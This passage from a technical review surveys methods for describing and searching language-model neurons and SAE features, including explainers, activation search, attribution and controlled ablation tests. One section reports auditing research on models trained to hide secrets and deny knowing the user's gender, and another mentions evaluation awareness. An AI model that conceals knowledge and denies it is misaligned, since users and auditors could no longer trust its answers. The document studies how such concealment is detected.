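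To avoid this, a builder could score the five descriptions separately, drop the ones that fail and merge near-duplicates. Merging is useful because PRISM always makes five clusters, even for a unit with one meaning. The method also needs about five times as many explainer calls, and Kopf and colleagues found that smaller explainers wrote poor or generic descriptions.

### Testing a description before storing it

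*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid descriptions that are wrong or too broad, which cause false hits. The system starts with several candidate descriptions based on a feature's exemplars. For each candidate, a language model writes a sentence that should activate the feature, and the system runs the sentence through the subject model. Depending on the activation, the system accepts the candidate, rejects it, revises it or tries another sentence. Finally, it combines the accepted candidates into one description.

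Neuronpedia's method described one feature of Qwen3-4B as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". The feature did not fire when SAGE tested it on "won't" and "don't". The revised description covers only the ending of "can't", so a user looking for units that respond to negative contractions in general would know to be careful with this feature.

Han and colleagues tested ten features in each of four layers of three models. For each description, a language model wrote new sentences to fit it, and a sentence counted as a success if it drove the feature above half of its highest exemplar activation. The average success rate across the twelve layers was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method. This test is relevant to search because it starts from the described concept and checks whether the unit responds. It also favours SAGE, which selects descriptions by a very similar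 test. SAGE's advantage was smaller when a model used the descriptions to predict activations on held-out passages, with an average correlation of 0.71 compared with 0.64 for Neuronpedia's method. GPT-5 wrote the descriptions for both methods, so the gains do not come from a stronger explainer.

The loop uses about 26,500 tokens per round of testing, so one round for each of Neuronpedia's 8.6 million new neurons would take about 228 billion tokens.

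Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report that revised descriptions from a similar loop beat the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model. But the loop produced up to four revisions per feature. If four revisions and the original were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance, so these figures are weak evidence that revision helps. Some individual corrections are still convincing. For example, one feature's original description was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, and the revision added that the text is informal French.

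Another approach is to test descriptions only while training the explainer. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first train a language model to produce Neuronpedia's descriptions from the features' decoder vectors alone. The model then writes six candidate descriptions for each of several thousand new features. Another model writes four texts to fit each candidate, and the candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of those texts. Further training makes the explainer more likely to write the highest-scoring candidate and less likely to write a plausible one with a lower score. The team repeats this once with candidates from the improved explainer.

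Neuronpedia's description of one Gemma 2 9B feature was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about HTML, written to fit this description, did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer described the feature as responding to the Dart programming language and its core library, and a sentence about Dart activated it more strongly than any passage Neuronpedia had recorded. With the new description, a search for Dart would find the feature, and many searches for web development would no longer return it.

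The following averages cover two layers in each of three models. The first column uses the same kind of test as SAGE's success rate, and the other columns use the input and output tests from Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

| Descriptions | Sentences that activate the feature | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default explainer | 27.4% | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 68.2% | 62.2% |
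| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 40.5% | 70.6% | 62.5% |
| SAEExplainer | 48.6% | 73.5% | 67.1% |

The default explainer, GPT-4o mini, is a small model, so using a stronger one with Neuronpedia's ordinary method also gives much of the improvement over the default descriptions.

He and colleagues also tested whether different features get similar descriptions, which would make them hard for a search to separate. From 2,000 Llama features, they took the 10% of pairs with the least similar decoder vectors and measured what share of them were also among the 10% of pairs with the most similar descriptions. If descriptions were unrelated to the vectors, the share would be about 10%. It was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's. By this measure, the default descriptions are worse than chance at distinguishing very different features, perhaps because many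 of them are generic phrases like "technical terms related to web development".

Each layer needs its own training run, which takes about ten hours on one graphics processor for an 8- or 9-billion-parameter model. For a Llama layer with 32,768 features, that is about one second per feature, plus the time for the test sentences. The explainer also has to be a version of the subject model.

### Translating a unit's vector into words

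Other systems describe a unit from its vector, without exemplars. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reports that an explainer trained on one set of autoencoders can describe features from other autoencoders without more training. The explainer still learns from filtered Neuronpedia descriptions, which are expensive to produce.

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* presents a method that doesn't need descriptions of features. Each autoencoder consists of two models: a verbalizer, which turns the subject model's activity at one token into text, and a reconstructor, which tries to recover the activity from that text. Training the two together rewards text that preserves information about the activity.

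In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave the verbalizer for Gemma 3 27B the vectors of individual SAE features, and it produced passable descriptions for some of them. Neuronpedia now offers this method, which costs less than using a frontier model and doesn't depend on how someone words a prompt or picks exemplars. But Lin and Chanin call their experiment "super unscientific" and don't know why the method sometimes works. The verbalizer learned from whole activity vectors, which usually combine many features, so a single feature's vector is an unusual input.

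The output also needs editing before it goes into an index. These verbalizers write three paragraphs, two about the wider context and then one about the token itself. Lin and Chanin got slightly better results using only the last paragraph when they compared this text with existing descriptions. Embedding all three could make a unit match queries about a context that has little to do with the unit.

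A bigger risk is that the verbalizer makes things up. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses verbalizer output saying that a model believes it is being tested. Existing checks cannot confirm that the model has this belief, because activity that only tracked benchmark formatting would give the same results. If such a claim went into the index, a search for "awareness of being tested" could return a unit that responds to multiple-choice layouts.

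The one comparison with ordinary descriptions is inconclusive. In *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, descriptions made with the verbalizer scored about the same on every test as descriptions based on exemplars. All the scores were close to chance, so either both sets of descriptions were poor or the tests did not work.

### Narrow descriptions and broad queries

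Correcting a description often makes it narrower, which can cause a search to miss relevant units. A user looking for every unit involved in English contractions would want the "can't" feature, but its corrected description may rank below vaguer ones that contain the word "contractions". Similarly, "Fatty Acid Transport" ranked below a much vaguer label in the biology search by Sawmya and colleagues.

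Selecting descriptions by activation can make them narrower. When He and colleagues raised the number of candidates per feature from two to ten, the descriptions became better at producing sentences that activate the feature but did worse on the output test. The team's explanation is that the candidates with the highest activations tend to have narrower meanings.

Narrower descriptions are not always more accurate, though. Paulo and colleagues described one feature from its strongest exemplars as being about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, and this description had a fuzzing accuracy of 0.80. Exemplars from the full range of activations led to a broader description that also mentions "buff" and the television character Buffy, with an accuracy of 0.95. For a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest exemplars gave a clear description with an accuracy of 0.89,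 while the full range gave a vague one about prepositions and articles, with 0.57. Writing both versions and keeping the one that scores higher is therefore safer than using the same sampling rule for every unit.

Precise descriptions can also contain words that make them match the wrong queries. SAGE's description of a feature for locks in program code adds that ordinary uses of "lock", "unlock" and "Sherlock" do not activate it. This helps a reader, but an embedding model may well place the text closer to "Sherlock Holmes" as a result. A database could show such exclusions to the user but leave them out of the text it embeds. It could also embed a broader category, such as "English contractions", alongside the narrow description, so that both broad and narrow queries find the unit.

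### A proposal for separate fields

Results from Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that combining descriptions of triggers and effects in one text is a bad idea. For Llama's MLP features, adding the two descriptions of effects to the exemplar-based one reduced the pass rate on the input test from 56.4% to 39.1%. An embedding of the combined text might also match queries about either part poorly.

An untested proposal is to give each unit two fields, one for what triggers it and one for what it promotes, and to embed them separately. If unit j has trigger descriptions tⱼ₁, tⱼ₂ and so on, and an effect description oⱼ, a query q would get two similarities:

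trigger similarity = the highest value of cos(φ(q), φ(tⱼₘ)) over all m

effect similarity = cos(φ(q), φ(oⱼ))

Users would rank units by the first number to detect a concept and by the second to steer. The effect field should list only what the unit promotes, and suppressed concepts should be stored elsewhere. Each field should have its own quality score, so a unit like the "reputation" feature can stay in the effect index even if nobody can describe its triggers. This design would require at least one more explainer call and one more vector per unit.

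In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that could supply these fields. It writes one description of what triggers a feature, another of the feature's effects, and a third that links the two. It scored 13.1 percentage points higher than SAGE on an input test and 38.9 points higher than TokenChange on an output test. It also chose better steering features on AxBench than filtering by output score did. These results support writing the descriptions separately, but Liu, Li and colleagues did not test whether separate fields improve search.

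### Measuring the effect on search

No published study appears to have measured search precision or recall before and after improving the descriptions. The tests above measure whether a description fits its unit, but not whether a user's query would return the right units.

Some evidence suggests that descriptions with better scores may not work better for search. Paulo and colleagues also tried embedding scoring, which treats a description as a query and checks whether its embedding is closer to passages on which the unit fires than to other passages. Across 800 descriptions, this score correlated only 0.28 with simulation scores. One description about conjunctions and logical operators scored 0.73 in simulation because it correctly predicted activity on the word "plus". Its embedding score was 0.43, below chance, because sentences that contain "plus" can be about anything.

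Tests of search engines for other material show how to run the missing test. For *FOTO* (2026), a search tool for astronomy figures, researchers wrote one query for each of about 300 figures and checked whether the figure was among the first 20 results. With only the captions in the index, recall was 0.491. Adding missing information helped far more here than improving the wording. Rewriting the captions raised recall to 0.512, while adding the paper's title to the original captions raised it to 0.914.

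For a neuron database, the queries should come from passages that activate a unit or from text that it promotes, because queries based on the descriptions would favour the descriptions they came from. The researchers would run the same queries on the old and new indexes, with the same embedding model and the same k. Counting how often the target unit appears in the top k results would measure recall for the target units. To measure precision, they would also have to test the other units in the results, since many of them may be relevant too.

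## Finding units by running the model instead

A user can also find units by running the model and measuring what the units do. This works for units with poor descriptions or none, but the user has to supply more than a phrase, such as sample text, labelled examples or a particular output to explain, depending on the method.

### Activation search

An activation search runs the user's text through the model and ranks the units by how strongly they fire. Neuronpedia offers one version, called search via inference. The user enters a passage, and the site lists the features with the highest activations on it. The user can also select some of the tokens to rank features by their total activation on those tokens alone. In an example from Neuronpedia's documentation, selecting the title "Great Expectations" in a sentence about Dickens brings up a feature that fires on the word "Great". This is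 typical because the search finds whatever the text activates, including units for individual words.

A newer version lists the most active features for each token separately. Lin explains that it covers only one set of features at a time, usually one layer, and that users can hide features that fire on too much text. The right limit depends on the concept. Lin was looking for a feature for words that start with Z, the kind of general feature in which absorption tends to leave gaps. Such a feature should fire more often than one for "zebra", so Lin raised the limit. The search found a candidate that fired on all 427 Z-words in a list of Scrabble words. A feature that fires on every word would also pass this test, so a full check would need words that start with other letters.

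Templeton and colleagues mostly used activation search to explore Claude 3 Sonnet. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features were for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks. But the most active features for a prompt often related to its syntax or punctuation. The researchers therefore used several prompts about a concept, kept the features that were active on all of them, and dropped those that were also active on prompts without the concept. They still found descriptions helpful, but for interpreting the features rather than finding them.

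With more text, the user can rank units by a difference in averages:

contrast of unit j = average activation on text with the concept − average activation on text without it

Huang and colleagues used a similar method for the activation ranking that beat GPT-4's descriptions in their test, as did Jørgensen and Hansen to match features to Stack Exchange tags. The two sets of text should match apart from the concept, so that the top units for Bible verses don't just respond to archaic English.

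Activation search can't find features that the autoencoder never learned. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet prompts that named London boroughs, had it describe the five most active features for each, and asked a person whether any of them was specific to the borough. Sonnet can list every borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in their largest autoencoder.

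### When the user cannot name the concept

A description search also requires the user to know what to search for. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied a case where the user doesn't. They trained models to keep secrets and had a smaller model, the auditor, try to guess them. One version of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a word such as "gold" without ever writing it. Another gave advice suited to a user of one gender but denied knowing the user's gender.

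To help the auditor, the researchers ranked the secret-keeper's SAE features by

score = average activation on chosen tokens × log(1 ÷ share of all text on which the feature fires)

The logarithm gives rare features higher scores. At the same activation, a feature that fires on one token in 10,000 scores four times as high as one that fires on one in ten. The auditor then saw either descriptions of the top features or the tokens closest to their vectors. The features were therefore chosen by their activations, and descriptions only helped the auditor interpret them.

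In most settings, this information improved the auditor's guesses about ordinary conversations. The same information from the model before it learned its secret generally gave no benefit or made the guesses worse, so the useful features reflected the secret. Tokens helped more than descriptions, which Cywiński and colleagues found broader and uneven in quality. The simpler method of starting the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" worked better than either, and with it the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on two of the three kinds of secret.

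In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 secret words and added a method that uses no units. They stored 26 million activation vectors from ordinary text, each with the passage it came from. They looked up the vectors closest to the secret-keeper's activations and had a language model guess the word from the matching passages. If close guesses such as "fire" for "flame" count as correct, this method succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 51% for SAE features and their descriptions. A model trained to answer questions about activations reached 80%.

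When the secret was the user's gender, SAE features led to the right answer 72% of the time, but only after the researchers removed every feature whose description didn't mention gender. Without this filter, accuracy fell to chance. Activation search had found useful features among many irrelevant ones, and the researchers needed the descriptions to pick them out. But an auditor can apply such a filter only after guessing that the secret involves gender.

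A user who wants to detect or steer a concept may not need to find a unit either. For ten AxBench concepts, Balasubramanian and Feizi made a direction from the difference in average activity between a few sentences with the concept and closely matched ones without it. This direction scored a text with the concept higher than one without it 89% of the time, compared with 70% for the SAE feature whose description defined the concept. The direction also steered better, scoring 0.20 on AxBench's scale of 0 to 2, compared with 0.02 for the features. Ten concepts is a small sample, but AxBench also found the same ranking at both layers it tested.

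### Attribution

Attribution ranks units by their estimated effect on a particular output, since a unit can fire strongly on a prompt without affecting the answer. The user supplies a prompt and a number to explain, usually the difference L between the logits of two possible next tokens.

Suppose feature j has activation aⱼ and decoder vector dⱼ. Ablating it changes the model's activity from h to h − aⱼdⱼ. If the change is small, then

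L(h) − L(h − aⱼdⱼ) ≈ aⱼ · (dⱼ · ∇L)

The right-hand side is the feature's attribution. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which L changes with each entry of h, so dⱼ · ∇L is the rate at which L changes as the feature gets stronger. For a neuron, the formula becomes aⱼ · ∂L/∂aⱼ. Activation search would rank a feature with an activation of 20 and a rate of 0.001 above one with an activation of 5 and a rate of 0.1, even though the first has an attribution of 0.02 logits and the second has an attribution of 0.5.

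Using gradients is faster than ablation because a single backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients during training, covers every unit, while ablation requires a separate run of the model for each one.

Templeton and colleagues tried this on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", comparing the right answer, Sacramento, with Albany. The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Ranked by activation, the Lakers feature came 70th and the California feature 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attribution. The researchers call this example somewhat cherry-picked. When they compared Sacramento with a different wrong answer, the features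 with high attribution sometimes included ones about trivia questions or geography in general.

The formula is a straight-line approximation, so it is less accurate for larger edits. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured this in four models. When they steered a feature by its highest observed activation, attribution nearly always predicted the direction of the effect. At five times that strength, the prediction for most features was off by more than half the actual effect per unit of steering.

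Attribution also misses units that are inactive on the prompt, because their aⱼ is zero. In the earlier invented example, neuron C was inactive while the model read verses, but strengthening it made the model quote scripture. For steering, it is better to replace aⱼ with the planned change in activation, which estimates the effect of that change whether or not the unit is already active.

### Searching the exemplars themselves

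A builder can keep the convenience of a text query without having an explainer write descriptions. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, do this for image models with an embedding model such as CLIP, which places images and text in the same space. For each neuron, they take the images that activate it most, crop them to the relevant region and average the embeddings:

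vⱼ = average of φ(x) over the exemplars x of neuron j

About 30 exemplars are enough for the average to settle. To search for a concept q, they rank the neurons by

cos(φ(q), vⱼ) − cos(φ(empty query), vⱼ)

The second term corrects for neurons that are close to any text. For the query "a photo of a dog", the empty query is "a photo of a". Users can also search with an image. Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens to check a skin-cancer classifier against the criteria doctors use for melanoma, and to find neurons tied to misleading patterns in the training data.

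This removes the errors an explainer makes when it puts exemplars into words, but not those that come from the exemplars themselves. Neuron A would still look like a neuron for Bible verses, because its exemplars all came from one devotional website. If a neuron responds to two unrelated things, its average may also lie between them and match neither well.

The same approach could work for a language model, with passages in place of images. Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions with exemplar passages in a similar way when they tested embedding scoring. A builder would have to embed about 27.5 million passages once to cover both directions of every neuron in Transluce's database. After that, queries would take no more compute than they do now.

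### Selecting features with a classifier

A user with labelled examples can train a classifier on the units' activations and keep the units it needs. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) applies this to SDXL-Turbo, a model that generates images from text. The method generates images of an object, such as a bird, and uses a segmentation model to label each patch of the image as bird or background. It then ranks the SAE features by how much larger their share of the total activation is on birds than on other objects. It keeps the fewest top-ranked features, up to 64, with which a classifier can separate bird from background at least 95% as accurately as with all the features.

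A second classifier sets the strength of the edit. To remove birds, ESSI uses the weakest edit that leaves this classifier detecting a bird in at most 5% of the patches where it detected one before. After the first set of images, ESSI runs entirely on stored activations, which saves a great deal of computation. SAeUron, an earlier method, instead generates images to test different numbers of features and different edit strengths.

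Baker tested both methods on 20 kinds of object, with strengths set by the classifier and strengths found by testing on generated images. The last column gives the computation per concept in trillions of operations.

| Method and choice of strength | Object removed | Other objects intact | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI, classifier | 67.6% | 99.0% | 28 |
| ESSI, generated images | 82.7% | 99.5% | 30,600 |
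| SAeUron, classifier | 72.2% | 97.8% | 250,000 |
| SAeUron, generated images | 93.7% | 98.3% | 250,000 |

ESSI's headline figure, about 9,000 times less computation than SAeUron, applies only to the first row, where a third of the objects remain. Testing strengths on generated images improves removal but reduces that factor to eight. For inserting an object into an image, Baker measured how much the edit changed an image classifier's score for that object compared with its scores for other objects. ESSI had the highest ratio of any method, 2.64, but only when strengths were tested on generated images. Without that testing it reached 1.99, compared with 2.59 for SAeUron.

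For a language model, the equivalent of the segmentation masks would be labels for individual words or passages, and a user may have to write those labels.

### Units that predict a behaviour without causing it

Activation searches and classifiers both choose units by correlation, so they can pick units that have no effect on the output. In a minimal example from Guo and colleagues, two numbers inside a model are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A classifier that reads the first predicts the output perfectly, but changing the first does nothing. They prove more broadly that when an edit pushes the model's activity in a direction in which it never varies across the recorded prompts, activations and outputs alone generally aren't enough to determine the size of the effect, or even whether it is positive or negative. Gradients can supply the missing information.

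One of their examples is Gemma-2-9B completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical test of importance ranked one feature first for this type of task, but ablating it barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the feature in 23rd place raised the probability from 34.9% to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, but their tests on eleven tasks point the same way:

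- When ablating a feature had any effect, attribution correctly predicted whether the answer became more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Predictions from a linear probe on the feature were right in 17% to 35%.
- In 28 groups of candidate features, attribution ranked the feature with the strongest steering effect first 16 times. The statistical test did so three times and the probe once.
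- Sets of up to ten features with high attribution had larger ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or by probe, in every model and task. They also beat sets chosen by the statistical test in three of the four models.

The probe's sign predictions were worse than coin-flipping partly because it read only the last token. It predicted no change for features that never fire there, and Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong. The comparison of sets tests selection rules only against each other, so it shows that attribution did better than the other rules but not whether those rules did better than chance.

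Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, did compare their features with random ones. They looked for features that predict when two Gemma 3 models will get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used eight datasets to remove features that mostly followed the answer letter, the layout of the prompt, the order of the options or the wording. They kept 55 of the rest, mainly those whose direction pushed consistently towards the right answer or the strongest wrong one.

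They then edited one feature at a time, setting it to zero, setting it to its average, or strengthening it. They measured how much each edit changed the margin, which is the right answer's logit minus the strongest wrong answer's logit. The random features were all active on the test questions, which makes them a stricter control than Monitor's random neurons.

| Tokens edited | Change in margin, selected features | Change in margin, random active features |
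|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.158 | 0.135 |
| Answer options | 0.216 | 0.159 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.154 | 0.237 |

For questions and options together, the average change in the margin, ignoring direction, was 0.187 for the selected features and 0.146 for the random ones. The difference is small but more than chance would explain. At the last token, the random features had the larger average effect.

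Almost no edits changed the answer. On questions and options, the selected features corrected 0.19% of wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for random features. But across 41,280 edits, they also broke 36 right answers while fixing 35 wrong ones. The features therefore predict errors and have some influence on the model's preferences, but they are no use for correcting errors.

A large effect does not show that a feature matters for the concept either. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested features chosen by an adapted version of HalluSAE, a method for detecting hallucinations. At the last token, these features changed the margin by 1.76 on average, more than seven times as much as random features, but they did not correct detectably more answers. A typical HalluSAE feature was active 58% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for the other two groups. Nearly all the HalluSAE features followed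 prompt layout, answer letters or similar patterns.

Rankings by activation can also leave out useful features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, took the 100 features that best separated examples of two behaviours and replaced the lower half with random picks from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 resulting sets steered Gemma-2-2B better than the original 100. A few wins in 32 attempts could be luck, but adding features whose vectors were similar to those of the top-ranked ones raised the success rate in every comparison, by between almost nothing and about 4.5 percentage points. Feature splitting may explain these gains, if only some of a concept's features ranked highly.

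### A combined procedure on one example

A user can combine these methods so that each makes up for some of the others' errors. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) combined some of them for concepts such as civility in public comments. They used labelled comments to rank SAE features with a classifier, read the Neuronpedia descriptions of the top-ranked ones, chose the relevant features by hand and steered with them. They then scored each feature on how steadily its effect grew with steering strength and how coherent the text remained. But they measured the effect by comparing the steered activity with the feature's own direction. Adding that direction is bound to raise this measure, so it can't confirm that the text contains more of the concept.

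A fuller procedure would add a description search and an independent test with controls. For example, a user suspects that the Bible neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, discussed earlier, make the model misjudge which of two decimals is larger, and wants a set of neurons to ablate. The counts below are invented.

The user first sets aside 640 number comparisons for the final test and doesn't look at the model's answers to them. The user then searches the neuron descriptions with four queries: "bible verses", "chapter and verse numbers", "quotations from scripture" and "books of the Bible". Taking the top 100 neurons for each query and removing duplicates leaves 250.

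To find neurons with poor descriptions, the user runs the model on 100 sentences that cite Bible verses and 100 ordinary sentences, and takes the 150 neurons with the largest difference in average activation. The verses should come from several translations, including modern ones. If 50 of these neurons are already on the list, there are now 350 candidates. This step adds Neuron B, described as "numbers separated by a colon".

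The user should then test each candidate on new sentences, 50 with verses and 50 without. The sentences without verses should resemble those with them, for example by containing clock times, football scores or old poetry. For each neuron, the user pairs every sentence that has a verse with every sentence that doesn't, and calculates the fraction of pairs in which the sentence with the verse activates the neuron more. A neuron unrelated to verses would score 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. A threshold of 0.6 would let through about 4% of such neurons, or about 15 if all 350 candidates were unrelated, while a threshold of 0.8 would let through almost none. Neuron A fails the test because it responds to a website's page header. Neuron B probably fails too, because it also fires on times and scores. The user may still want to test B separately, since a neuron that responds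 to any pair of numbers could well affect number comparison.

Suppose 80 neurons pass. The user ablates them all together and measures accuracy on the 640 comparisons. The user then does the same with two kinds of control set, each also containing 80 neurons:

- 99 random sets, from the same layers and with similar activations on the questions. If these raise accuracy as much, the gain comes from disrupting the model in general.
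- Ten sets for unrelated concepts, such as recipes or chess, which the user finds by the same steps. If these raise accuracy as much, the gain has nothing to do with the Bible.

If r of the R random sets do at least as well as the Bible neurons, the probability of such a result by chance is about

p = (1 + r) ÷ (1 + R)

When none of 99 random sets does as well, p is 0.01. The whole test takes 110 sets and 70,400 answers, about a ninth of what testing Monitor's 500 neurons one at a time would take.

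The user can also ablate the neurons from the description search and those from the activation search separately, each with a control set of the same size. This shows whether the descriptions contributed anything that activations alone would have missed. Finally, the user should check that the model can still read clock times and quote scripture after the ablation.

To steer instead of ablating, the user would also need candidates that activation search can't find, such as neuron C. The user can get some from the gradient on prompts where the model is about to quote something, even if those neurons are inactive. The controls would be random directions and sets of neurons for unrelated concepts, both changing the model's activity by the same total amount. A separate judge would rate the text for the concept and for fluency.
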